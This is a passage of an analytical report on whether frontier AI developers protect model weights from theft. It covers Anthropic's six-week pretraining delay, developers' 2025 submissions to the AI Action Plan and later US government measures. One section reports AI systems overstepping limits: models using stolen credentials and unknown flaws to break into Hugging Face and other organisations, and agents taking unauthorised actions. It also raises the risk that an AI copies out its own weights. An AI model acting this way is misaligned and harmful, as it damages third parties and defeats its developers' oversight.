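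On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would not keep. Even before the change, they thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, the old promise was always weak evidence that Anthropic believed in the danger, and an observer can learn little about that belief from its withdrawal. The change is better evidence about how much strong security would slow development, because Anthropic gave up the promise when keeping it looked likely to require a long delay, and said so before the promise came due.

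### The pauses of summer 2026

A few months later, a series of incidents gave several developers a reason to reconsider. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nine days later Anthropic reported that its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta and Google disclosed similar cases in August and September.

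In August OpenAI paused internal work on its new model, Astra, wherever that work did not meet new security requirements. In September it halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

Both companies were worried about models that could attack other people's computers and about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, doing things nobody had authorised. Neither was responding to a known theft of weights. Both problems overlap with theft, since an AI that can break into someone else's network might also copy its own weights out of the developer's. But the companies acted after they had been publicly embarrassed and other firms had been harmed, and even a leader who had never believed in catastrophe would have wanted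 to prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

The episode is better evidence of slack, meaning effort that Anthropic could have put into security earlier but spent on something else. The company could reassign about 150 engineers and still carry on its business, so it had enough people but had preferred to have them build products. Restricting access to sensitive systems required no invention, and RAND had recommended it in 2024.

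Some of the new work would have been much harder before 2026. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, which he considered typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is replacing outside software with its own and that Claude speeds up the work. People would have needed far longer to do the same in 2024. Leaders may also have thought the danger was further away then. So the transfers show that developers had unused capacity for security, but they don't show that developers had ignored a danger they already thought urgent.

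### A delay for the sake of the weights

Anthropic's next step is better evidence that a developer will slow down for security. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Dario Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its central paragraph. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei wrote that no known or suspected incident had prompted the decision.

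The company also set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Moving people who build new models sets a company back more in a race than moving people who build products. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has held back the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei described the delays as costly.

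Six weeks can be a significant share of an AI company's lead. Amodei estimated that American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months, and rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest American rival, it gave up nearly half of that lead. If it was six months ahead of the best Chinese model, it gave up nearly a quarter.

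Anthropic gave this up without waiting for its rivals. That is consistent with Karnofsky's argument, because he had opposed a binding promise and a pause of perhaps years. Since April 2026 the policy has also mentioned that Anthropic might pause in cases its promises do not cover. The delay supports his claim that a company without such promises can still choose to be careful. It also makes it harder to excuse earlier security gaps that a few weeks' work would have closed.

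*Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, doubts that the sacrifice was real. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November or will see training begin in January, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling, and released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though funds that track a share index also had to buy them that day. Fortune's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reported a jump. If investors reward a delay, a company that did not believe in the danger might delay too.

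But Anthropic had already disclosed the decision in October, in the document it filed before selling shares. It listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement in such a document carries legal risk, so it believes the company did postpone something. A company that expected to profit from the delay would have had less reason to present it as a risk.

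The sceptics have a stronger case about the standard itself. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better security than it had at the time, but he did not claim that it would reach SL4 or SL5. Unless the company says which attackers it now expects to stop, outsiders cannot tell whether the six weeks produced a large or small improvement.

Amodei's other proposals show how much a developer's willingness to slow down depends on its rivals. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, with exceptions for safety and security work. It also wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. These waits are meant to slow the automation of AI research, not to prevent theft, but the wait Anthropic accepts alone is much shorter than the one it proposes for everyone. We would expect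 this if developers believe in the danger but fear falling behind rivals. A company that did not believe in the danger might still propose the longer wait if it assumed Congress would never agree to it.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. However, according to KTVU, he still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, more than he argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs.

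Anthropic may soon have to decide whether to delay again. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." A second delay would hurt the company more than the first, especially if a rival had released a better model in the meantime.

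## What did developers ask the US government for in 2025?

If a private firm cannot stop the most capable states from stealing its models on its own, a developer that fears such theft should ask the government for whatever it lacks. If the obstacle is cost, it should ask for rules that require its rivals to spend money on security too. Either request takes a few pages of text and doesn't delay any model. Asking is so easy that it is only weak evidence of a company's sincerity, but a company has less excuse for not asking than for not building the security itself.

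On 6 February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited the public to suggest priorities for a national AI Action Plan, which gave developers a good opportunity to make requests. The office wanted ideas for sustaining American dominance in AI and for sparing companies unnecessarily burdensome requirements. By the time the comment period closed on 15 March, 10,068 people and organisations had sent relevant responses, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the federal page that collects them.

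The companies wrote with the Trump administration in mind. Vice President J.D. Vance had just told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and the technology newsletter Platformer noted that the word "safety" rarely appeared in the developers' answers. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* suggests that Anthropic presented the risks of AI as matters of national security to make them easier for the administration to accept. Just Security, a law and policy journal, compared many of the submissions and found concern about China's progress in nearly all of them. The companies' specific requests are therefore a better guide to what they believed than their vocabulary, which is a poor one.

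### Anthropic's eight requests

Anthropic (2025) answered on 6 March. It expected AI intellectually equal to Nobel Prize winners in most fields as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Under the heading "Dramatically improve the security of U.S. frontier labs", it argued that the theft of even one frontier model could badly damage the American system of export controls on chips. A country that cannot buy the chips to train such a model could steal the model instead. With that heading, Anthropic also conceded, in general terms, that security at the labs was not good enough. It then made eight requests.

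Anthropic asked for classified and unclassified channels through which AI companies and intelligence agencies could share information about threats. These would resemble the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers in sectors such as electricity and finance. Companies would also report foreign attempts to misuse their models. Developers could organise the unclassified channels among themselves, but only the government can decide to share its intelligence.

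Two other requests concerned foreign AI programmes more than theft. Anthropic wanted companies and intelligence agencies, including those of close allies such as Britain, to work together to monitor adversaries' AI capabilities. It also wanted the government to make intelligence on foreign AI development a top priority, for early warning and to support export controls. Such monitoring might reveal that a foreign laboratory was using a stolen American model, but it would not make the model harder to steal.

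Anthropic asked for faster security clearances "to aid collaboration", so that people in the industry could work with the agencies and, presumably, read classified warnings. This request was narrower than Nevo's proposal that the government help screen AI workers. A company could get most of the benefit Anthropic described by clearing a dozen of its security staff, without anyone screening the engineers who handle the weights.

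Anthropic also asked for two sets of standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One would cover the digital and physical security of the computing clusters that train and run AI. The other would cover confidential computing, one of RAND's urgent measures, and would give chip makers and cloud companies a definite specification to build to. Large chip buyers could have written their own specification, though with less authority. Anthropic did not say which class of attacker either set of standards should stop.

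Only one of the eight requests would have put a direct duty on Anthropic. In it, Anthropic proposed that the government encourage better security by setting procurement requirements for AI systems that serve federal agencies. Such rules would bind only companies that sell to the government. They might also cover only the copies of a model that the government uses, and a thief could then take identical weights from a less protected server. To prevent this, the rules would have to cover every copy of any model the government buys, and Anthropic did not say whether its proposed rules would.

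Anthropic's last request was that the Department of Energy, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, and the Director of National Intelligence study advanced security requirements that "may become appropriate" for highly agentic models. Anthropic mentioned control over these models as well as their security, so it was presumably also worried that a model might act against its developer. This request was the closest it came to asking about protection at the level of SL5.

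None of these requests includes a security level, a deadline or a budget. Anthropic was more precise about electricity, proposing an extra 50 gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027. It defended that target partly on security grounds, warning that developers short of power might move training or weight storage to countries where others could steal or seize the weights. But Anthropic expected Nobel-level AI within about two years, so it had at least as much reason to set a date for security as for electricity.

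At the end of its submission, Anthropic urged the administration to encourage companies to share more about how they test their models and prevent theft, aiming for a common standard of disclosure. It did not ask for a law requiring this. It went a little further on testing, saying that developers "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them. It proposed no similar duty to protect model weights. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* described the steps Anthropic wanted as "nothing particularly stringent", which seems fair.

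### OpenAI's offer of an exchange

In a submission dated 13 March 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the government, overseen by the Department of Commerce (Lehane, 2025). Companies would share what they had learned and give officials access where appropriate. In return, the government would provide tools and classified intelligence about threats, including economic espionage by China, and would create one "front door" through which a company could reach all the relevant agencies.

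Companies that took part would also get relief from state law. Lehane cited 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year. He asked for protection from liability and for preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws, for rules "that focus on frontier model security". His example was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in September 2024. That bill would have required developers of the largest models to protect them against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. OpenAI's proposal therefore asked for help against spies and also for exemption from the kind of state law that would have required developers to guard against them.

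There is a reasonable case for preemption, since one national rule is easier to follow than fifty different ones. Lehane proposed to replace state security duties with a partnership that companies could decline to join. A developer that feared theft could instead ask Congress to replace them with a federal duty. Lehane also acknowledged that preemption would take an act of Congress, so the administration could not have delivered that part of the deal alone.

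OpenAI's most specific remarks about protecting model weights concerned data centres abroad. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration had sorted countries into three tiers and capped the number of advanced chips that many of them could buy. Lehane wanted to put more countries in the top tier and remove the chip caps for that tier. In exchange, data centres in those countries could face security requirements, such as protection for model weights, controls on staff, and bans on Chinese equipment and on dealings with hostile military or intelligence services. Countries with a record of letting chips leak to China would face further conditions.

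These would be real obligations, and OpenAI deserves some credit for including weight security and personnel security. But they were conditions for building more abroad. Lehane suggested no equivalent requirements for data centres in the United States, where a thief could steal the same models.

Export controls on model weights are a separate matter from security, because they restrict where a company may send its models but don't prevent theft. Companies disagreed about them. Anthropic wanted controls on "certain model weights". Lehane wrote that such controls, "if any", should balance protecting American technology against spreading it. According to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), IBM wanted the government to control hardware but not weights.

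OpenAI also asked for faster facility clearances so that it could build custom models for national security agencies. A company needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work, and getting one could take a year or longer. It must also meet security rules to get one, so its defences might improve as a side effect, at least for the classified work.

For ordinary government contracts, OpenAI mostly wanted faster approval. It complained that the federal process for approving cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the commercial sector, with no clear evidence of better protection. It suggested a faster process with conditions such as passing a recent independent attack test and fixing every flaw found. The existing process protects the government's data more than the developer's weights, so loosening it would not necessarily make the weights easier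 to steal. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic saw government purchasing as a way to improve developers' security.

### Google, Meta and the joint submission

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), also dated 13 March, does not mention model weights or their theft. The closest requests are in a passage about modernising the government's own use of AI, where Google proposed joint research on data-centre security, chip security and confidential computing, and more sharing of information about threats to AI systems. Elsewhere it wanted NIST to develop guidelines for "responsible scaling and security protocols" and allied countries to agree on suitable protocols for frontier models. Google may have had theft in mind when it made these requests.

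Like OpenAI, Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. It also opposed mandatory disclosures that might reveal trade secrets or show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. That objection applies much less to telling the public, or only the government, which class of attacker a company can stop.

Google had a particular reason to ask the government to require the safeguards of all developers. The month before, Google DeepMind had updated its safety framework and warned that its own adoption of the safeguards might depend on what other developers did. Google instead asked for guidelines, voluntary evaluations and international agreement on standards. These might eventually lead to a common requirement, but a company held back mainly by its rivals could have asked for one directly.

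Meta had less need to protect its weights, because it gave away those of many of its models. Platformer reports that Meta devoted most of its submission to defending this practice and warned that export controls on open models would help China. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports that Amazon asked for help with electricity, chips and training for workers, while Microsoft asked for electricity, data and better cybersecurity in general. It mentions no request from either company about security at AI labs, although such short summaries could easily leave one out. Both companies host other developers' models, so they would have to carry out much of any programme to protect weights.

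The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also sent a submission on 14 March. The forum, which already had a programme of work on securing frontier models, asked the government to support research on testing and managing risk, promote international standards, test models for dangerous capabilities and help agencies share information. It argued that developers need the government's unique knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear threats to test their models. The same argument applies to knowledge of foreign spies, but the forum did not say so and made no specific request about model weights.

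A joint submission can contain only what every member will accept, so this omission is weak evidence about any one of them. But if each developer was unwilling to pay for strong security unless the others did too, the forum was the obvious place to ask for a common rule.

At least one respondent, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), did ask for SL5 by name. It wanted NIST to write standards for protecting model weights equivalent to RAND's SL4 and SL5, and wanted the government to prioritise research on the technology needed to meet them. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that state attacks may exceed what even the richest companies can counter alone. It also proposes classified briefings for developers and designating AI as critical infrastructure, like power grids. Even though IAPS would not have had to pay for any of this, it did not ask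 for a law requiring developers to meet the standards. But its submission shows that a respondent could present SL5 to this administration as a matter of American leadership.

### What each request would have cost the company

The requests that bear on security differ in what the developer would have given in return.

| Developer | What it asked for | What it would owe | Would it bind the developer? |
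|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Channels for sharing threat intelligence | Reports of foreign misuse of its models | No, apart from secrecy rules |
| Anthropic | Collaboration with agencies on monitoring adversaries' AI | Staff time and expertise | No |
| Anthropic | Higher priority for intelligence on foreign AI | Nothing | No |
| Anthropic | Faster clearances for industry staff | Background investigations of the staff concerned | Only those staff |
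| Anthropic | Standards for computing clusters | Nothing at first | Only if a law or contract adopted them |
| Anthropic | Standards for confidential computing | Nothing at first | Only if a law or contract adopted them |
| Anthropic | Security incentives through procurement | Stronger security for systems that serve the government | Yes, if it sold to the government |
| Anthropic | A study of advanced security requirements | Nothing | No |
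| OpenAI | Threat intelligence, with relief from state laws and liability | Information and access for officials | No, companies could decline to join |
| OpenAI | Weight and staff security in data centres abroad | The cost of meeting the requirements | Yes, as a condition of building there |
| OpenAI | Faster facility clearances | Compliance with the rules for classified work | Only if it sought such work |
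| Google | Threat sharing and joint security research | A share of the research | No |
| Google | Guidelines for security protocols | Nothing at first | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Government testing and information-sharing | Cooperation with voluntary tests | No |

No developer in the table asked for any mandatory security level, including SL5, for frontier models in the United States. The two binding proposals would apply only to companies that chose to sell to the government or build data centres abroad. The procurement rules might still have put considerable pressure on developers, because few would want to lose such a large customer. Anthropic's proposal could have had much of the effect of a law if officials had set the procurement standard at SL4 and applied it to every copy of a model.

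### Did they ask for what only a state can supply?

Intelligence is the best match. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for classified information about threats, and Google asked for more threat sharing without saying whether the information should be classified. The request for clearances belongs with these, since company staff need clearances to read classified warnings.

Developers mostly did not ask for the other things that only a state can supply. None asked the government to investigate the people who work with weights, or to change employment law so that companies could monitor them more closely. None asked for agencies' undisclosed methods of resisting tampering, or for official accreditation of secure buildings. Anthropic's proposed standards and Google's joint research might have led towards some of these, but only after years of further work.

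No developer asked for government hackers to attack its defences, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted government experts to examine their models for dangerous capabilities. The developers may have worried that such a test would embarrass them or give an intelligence agency detailed knowledge of their systems.

The developers also did not ask for public money to build secure data centres. Lehane wanted the government to help finance data centres in general, through loans, tax credits, guaranteed purchases of computing power and possibly a sovereign wealth fund, but he did not propose making any of this money conditional on better security. Seven months later, in another submission to the same White House office, OpenAI (2025) reported that its Stargate data-centre programme had more than $400 billion in planned investment over three years. Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 centres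 would cost tens of billions of dollars. If they cost $40 billion, that would be about a tenth of Stargate's planned investment.

Some of these gaps have innocent explanations. In March 2025 nobody had published a detailed list of what a developer would need for SL5, and companies may have raised sensitive requests with officials in private. But RAND's study had been public for ten months, and senior staff at frontier companies had contributed to it. A company that had planned seriously for SL5 and found that it couldn't go further without the government's help should have had a fairly specific list of requests. Anthropic's eight requests look like the beginning of one. They modestly support the infeasibility explanation in Anthropic's case, and the submissions from OpenAI and Google support it less.

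### Would a company that doubted the danger ask for the same things?

A developer that did not believe AI was dangerous would still have reason to make most of these requests. Government warnings about Chinese spies protect trade secrets whether or not AI is dangerous, and taxpayers pay for them. Security clearances help companies get government contracts. Security standards reassure customers, and strict purchasing rules favour companies that can already meet them. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm that sells this kind of protection, also called for strong safeguards around AI systems and their training data, according to PYMNTS.

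Developers could also have had a commercial motive for raising competition with China. OpenAI presented its proposed ban on certain Chinese models partly as a defence against intellectual property theft, but Fortune (2025) reported that many people saw it as a dig at DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap model had surprised the industry two months earlier. The proposal could have served both purposes, because a company that truly feared Chinese espionage would also have been glad to see a competitor shut out.

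A few of Anthropic's positions are harder to explain by profit. It wanted a study of how to keep control of highly agentic models, suggested that the law might one day require it to test for catastrophic risks, and invited the government to compare its security with its rivals'. A company that expected AI to remain an ordinary product would have little reason to take these positions. They are some evidence that Anthropic believes in the danger, but weak evidence, because the study would impose no obligations, Anthropic already tested its models voluntarily, and the security disclosure would also be voluntary.

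The lack of any request for a binding security level is more of a problem for the cost explanation, under which a company should want rules that bind its rivals equally. Such a company might have kept quiet because it thought the request hopeless, since the administration had asked for ways to avoid burdensome rules. That reason is less convincing for Anthropic, which mentioned a legal duty to test models in the same submission. Anthropic may have thought officials needed evidence of danger before they would accept any mandate, since it gave that reason for building the government's ability to test models. But a duty to protect weights would also have cost Anthropic more than a duty to do the testing it was already doing.

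The method used earlier, again with invented numbers, can show roughly how much these requests should change an observer's estimate. The observer starts with a 50% probability that a company's leaders believe in the danger. If 90% of believing companies and 80% of doubting ones would ask for threat intelligence, seeing that request raises the probability only to 53%. The observer also sees that the company did not ask for a mandatory security level. If 70% of believing companies would leave that request out, many of them for political reasons, and 95% of doubting companies would leave it out, the two observations together put the probability at 45%, close to where it started. This assumes that the two choices are independent given what the leaders believe.

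Asking for relief from state laws on frontier models, as OpenAI and Google did, is somewhat stronger evidence of doubt. If half of believing companies and 80% of doubting ones would make that request, the observer's probability falls to 34%. That drop is probably too large, because a company that dislikes regulation will tend both to seek relief from state rules and to avoid asking for federal ones, so the observer would be counting the same attitude twice. The figure also shouldn't be applied to a company that asked Congress to replace the state duties with a federal security duty, though neither OpenAI nor Google asked for that in March 2025.

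## What help has the government given since?

If private firms need government help to protect their models from the most capable states, their security should improve when they get it. Between July 2025 and December 2026, the federal government promised to work with developers on security, Congress told the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on preventing theft, and officials tested many models. But the publicly known help included little that companies could not get for themselves.

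### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, four months after developers sent in their requests. Only one of its recommendations is about protecting developers. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, several agencies should work with leading American developers to help the private sector protect its AI from hackers, insiders and other threats. The agencies include the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. The recommendation has no budget or deadline.

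The plan comes closest to SL5 in a passage about data centres where military and intelligence agencies will run AI on secret data. It says these must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". A developer's own training clusters would benefit only indirectly, for instance if the agencies' orders led manufacturers to make more secure equipment.

| What developers requested | Closest recommendation in the plan |
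|---|---|
| Threat information from the government (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google) | A centre for sharing information about AI security threats among critical infrastructure sectors |
| More intelligence on foreign AI (Anthropic) | Agencies should prioritise, collect and distribute it |
| Faster clearances for industry staff (Anthropic) | None |
| Security standards for computing clusters (Anthropic) | Standards for high-security data centres, for military and intelligence use |
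| Standards for confidential computing (Anthropic) | None |
| Security incentives through procurement (Anthropic) | None; the new purchasing rules concern ideological bias |
| A study of security for highly agentic models (Anthropic) | Research on controlling AI systems and making them robust |
| Security conditions for data centres abroad (OpenAI) | Exports of complete AI systems should meet US-approved security requirements |

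The plan is much more detailed about building data centres. It makes six recommendations for faster permits, federal land and quicker environmental reviews, and a seventh to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of the centres.

Anthropic welcomed the plan the day it appeared and wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission. It praised the plan's attention to "security coordination" and urged the administration to keep investing in CAISI. Its two main complaints were that the administration was letting Nvidia sell H20 chips to China and that the plan did too little to make developers report on their safety testing. Anthropic did not mention the missing clearances or the missing standards for confidential computing.

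### How a security playbook became guidance

On 11 June, six weeks before the plan appeared, House members introduced a more ambitious proposal, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. AIP's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), a page from a science policy news service, lists one Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors and no further action on the bill.

The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (AGORA, 2025) would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" against theft by states and other well-resourced attackers. The NSA would have had to identify which levels of security, if any, need substantial government involvement, and describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment. A public answer from the NSA would have been the best available test of the claim that protection is infeasible, because the agency knows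 the attackers and does not sell AI models.

The playbook also appeared as section 411 in a printed version of H.R. 5167, a House intelligence bill (U.S. Congress, 2025). In November 2025 a senator introduced a related bill, S. 3202, which omitted the question about government involvement and the hypothetical project (AGORA, *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, 2025). Congress enacted a shorter provision as section 6601 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, which took effect on 18 December 2025.

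| | House bill (H.R. 3919) | Senate bill (S. 3202) | Law (section 6601) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the NSA must write | A playbook | Guidance | Guidance |
| Names model weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Covers vetting of staff | Yes | Yes | Not by name |
| Which security levels need the government | Yes | No | No |
| Plan for a hypothetical government project | Yes | No | No |
| Contact with developers | Interviews and visits | Interviews and visits | At the NSA's discretion |
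| Final report to Congress | Within 270 days | Within 365 days | None required |
| Duties for private developers | None | None | None |

The House bill would have required the NSA to give Congress a final report, including a public version, by mid-September 2026. Section 6601 sets no deadline. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) lets the NSA provide computing resources to companies that work with it voluntarily. It also lets the NSA share its guidance at a classified level with recipients it chooses, so some developers may have received advice that the public doesn't know about.

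### The one law that could bind a developer

Section 1513 of the same defence act requires the Defense Department to write security requirements for the AI it buys and put them into its contracts. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to what the government's own national security systems have. In its alert *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring calls the provision "an important first" and expects the rules to become part of the department's existing certification programme for contractors.

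According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the rules cover AI systems that the department acquires and all associated components of their development, such as source code, training methods and model weights. On a literal reading, they could cover the developer's own copies of the weights as well as those on a military server. That would close the main gap in Anthropic's proposal for procurement rules.

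The department may not read the law so broadly, because Congress also told it to tailor the rules narrowly and to weigh the benefits of security against "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI. The department therefore has to consider the same delays that make companies reluctant to adopt strong security. The law required it to update Congress on its progress by 16 June 2026 but sets no date by which contractors must comply.

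The rules also do not cover developers without a defence contract. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reported in May 2026 that the Pentagon had reached agreements with seven AI companies to use their products on classified networks. Anthropic was not one of them, because it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. Anthropic had proposed using procurement to improve security, but the resulting rules might not apply to it.

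Another section of the act, 1512, concerns the Defense Department's own AI security policy and places no general duty on developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which helped companies and agencies exchange information about cyberattacks, expired on 30 January 2026, and that in April Congress was still considering whether to renew it. Companies can share threat information without that law, but its expiry did not ease the exchange that Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for.

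### What agencies have delivered

The government's most visible help has been testing models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to new models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had in 2024. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with fewer safeguards so that testers can see what a model could do in the wrong hands. Jessica Ji of CSET said that CAISI has far fewer staff and less computing power than the companies it tests (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

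These tests can help a developer decide how much security a model needs, but they do not show whether a spy could steal it. The attack exercises in Nevo's proposed programme would test that. Giving officials early access to the model could create another place to steal it from, depending on how the developer provides that access.

The NSA has published general advice. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* summarises the agency's March 2026 guidance on weaknesses in training data, models, software, hardware and outside services. In April the agency joined Australian and other authorities in issuing advice on adopting AI agents carefully (NSA, 2026). A developer could use some of this, but neither document provides classified warnings or government vetting.

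The NSA also has an office for AI security. The office's page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, mentions partnerships with industry but defines its mission as protecting national security systems and the defence industrial base. A frontier developer with defence contracts may belong to that base, at least for its military work. It is less clear what the office would do for a developer's commercial models.

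President Trump issued two relevant documents in June 2026. The first, an executive order of 2 June, states a US policy of protecting American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries". The order's text, in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), contains little that would help developers protect theirs. It orders agencies to defend their own computers, set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and test how well AI models can hack. The clearinghouse might help developers indirectly, because they use some of the same software as everyone else.

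The order also created a voluntary scheme for developers to give officials access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The government must protect the model from insiders and hackers during that time. The order rules out any mandatory licence for new models. But Breaking Defense (2026) reports that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments of how dangerous their models are to computer security.

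The second document, a memorandum of 5 June called NSPM-11, deals more directly with theft. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that it tells agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* adds that the protection should cover distillation, in which a rival trains an imitation on a model's answers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to officials including the heads of the CIA, the FBI and the government's personnel office. Together, these agencies could provide much of the intelligence and vetting that companies lack.

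A memorandum helps a company only if the agencies act on it. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) still argued on 30 November that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". The think tank IAPS had made a similar appeal in May, asking for stronger protection of model weights and better information sharing, according to Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks*. These appeals suggest, but do not prove, that agencies had not taken on the task.

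### The directive of June 2026

Ten days after the executive order, the government showed how quickly it can restrict access to a model. On 12 June, when Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not easily comply in any other way.

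The government gave two reasons for the directive, which was an export control. It regarded the models as technology essential to national security, and it disagreed with Anthropic about a supposed jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's refusals, that adversaries might exploit. Neither reason involved a known theft of weights. The directive came with no help for the company in protecting the models.

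A rule like this might still reduce the risk of theft. Fewer people could use the model, and a foreign government may find it easier to pressure its own citizens, especially if they have family at home. But nationality is a crude substitute for vetting. If foreign nationals held 40 of the 100 accounts in the earlier example, removing them would lower the thief's chance of getting in from 63% to 45%. Requiring a second person's approval would lower it further without removing anyone.

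The rule could also remove people who protect the models, because many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. Parts of the government also lost access to one of the models. Less than two weeks after the directive, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the NSA's case in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

The conflict had eased somewhat by the time RUSI's commentary appeared. After meeting technology executives at the G7 summit in France, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security, and the White House and the company began working on a way to assess the severity of flaws in AI models. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos in November, so the directive did not keep these product lines off the market permanently.

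RUSI describes the episode as part of a longer dispute between Anthropic and the government. The government had already designated the company a "supply chain risk" after they disagreed over military uses, and Anthropic had sued. That history may make a developer less willing to ask for help. To get useful help, it would have to show officials where its security is weak, and the government might use that information to restrict its products.

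### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these terms is specifically about model weights, although a company could count protecting them among its internal controls.

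The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it does not give developers the binding common standard they would need if the cost explanation is right. An outside auditor could still be useful if companies let it test their defences against theft and publish which class of attacker those defences can stop.

RAND has described four ways of organising security for frontier AI. The government could enforce standards on high-risk developers, it could authorise developers for federal use, an industry consortium could certify its members, or companies could regulate themselves while the government helps with standards, intelligence and expertise. American policy at the end of 2026 was closest to the last of these, though the public part of it contained more self-regulation than government help. The Defense Department's contract rules could add some federal authorisation.

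### What remains secret

Much of the government's cooperation with developers happens out of public view. In August 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". The administration had invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to discuss the voluntary testing scheme, according to *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the resulting framework was still unpublished, so it was unclear which models it covered and who had access to it.

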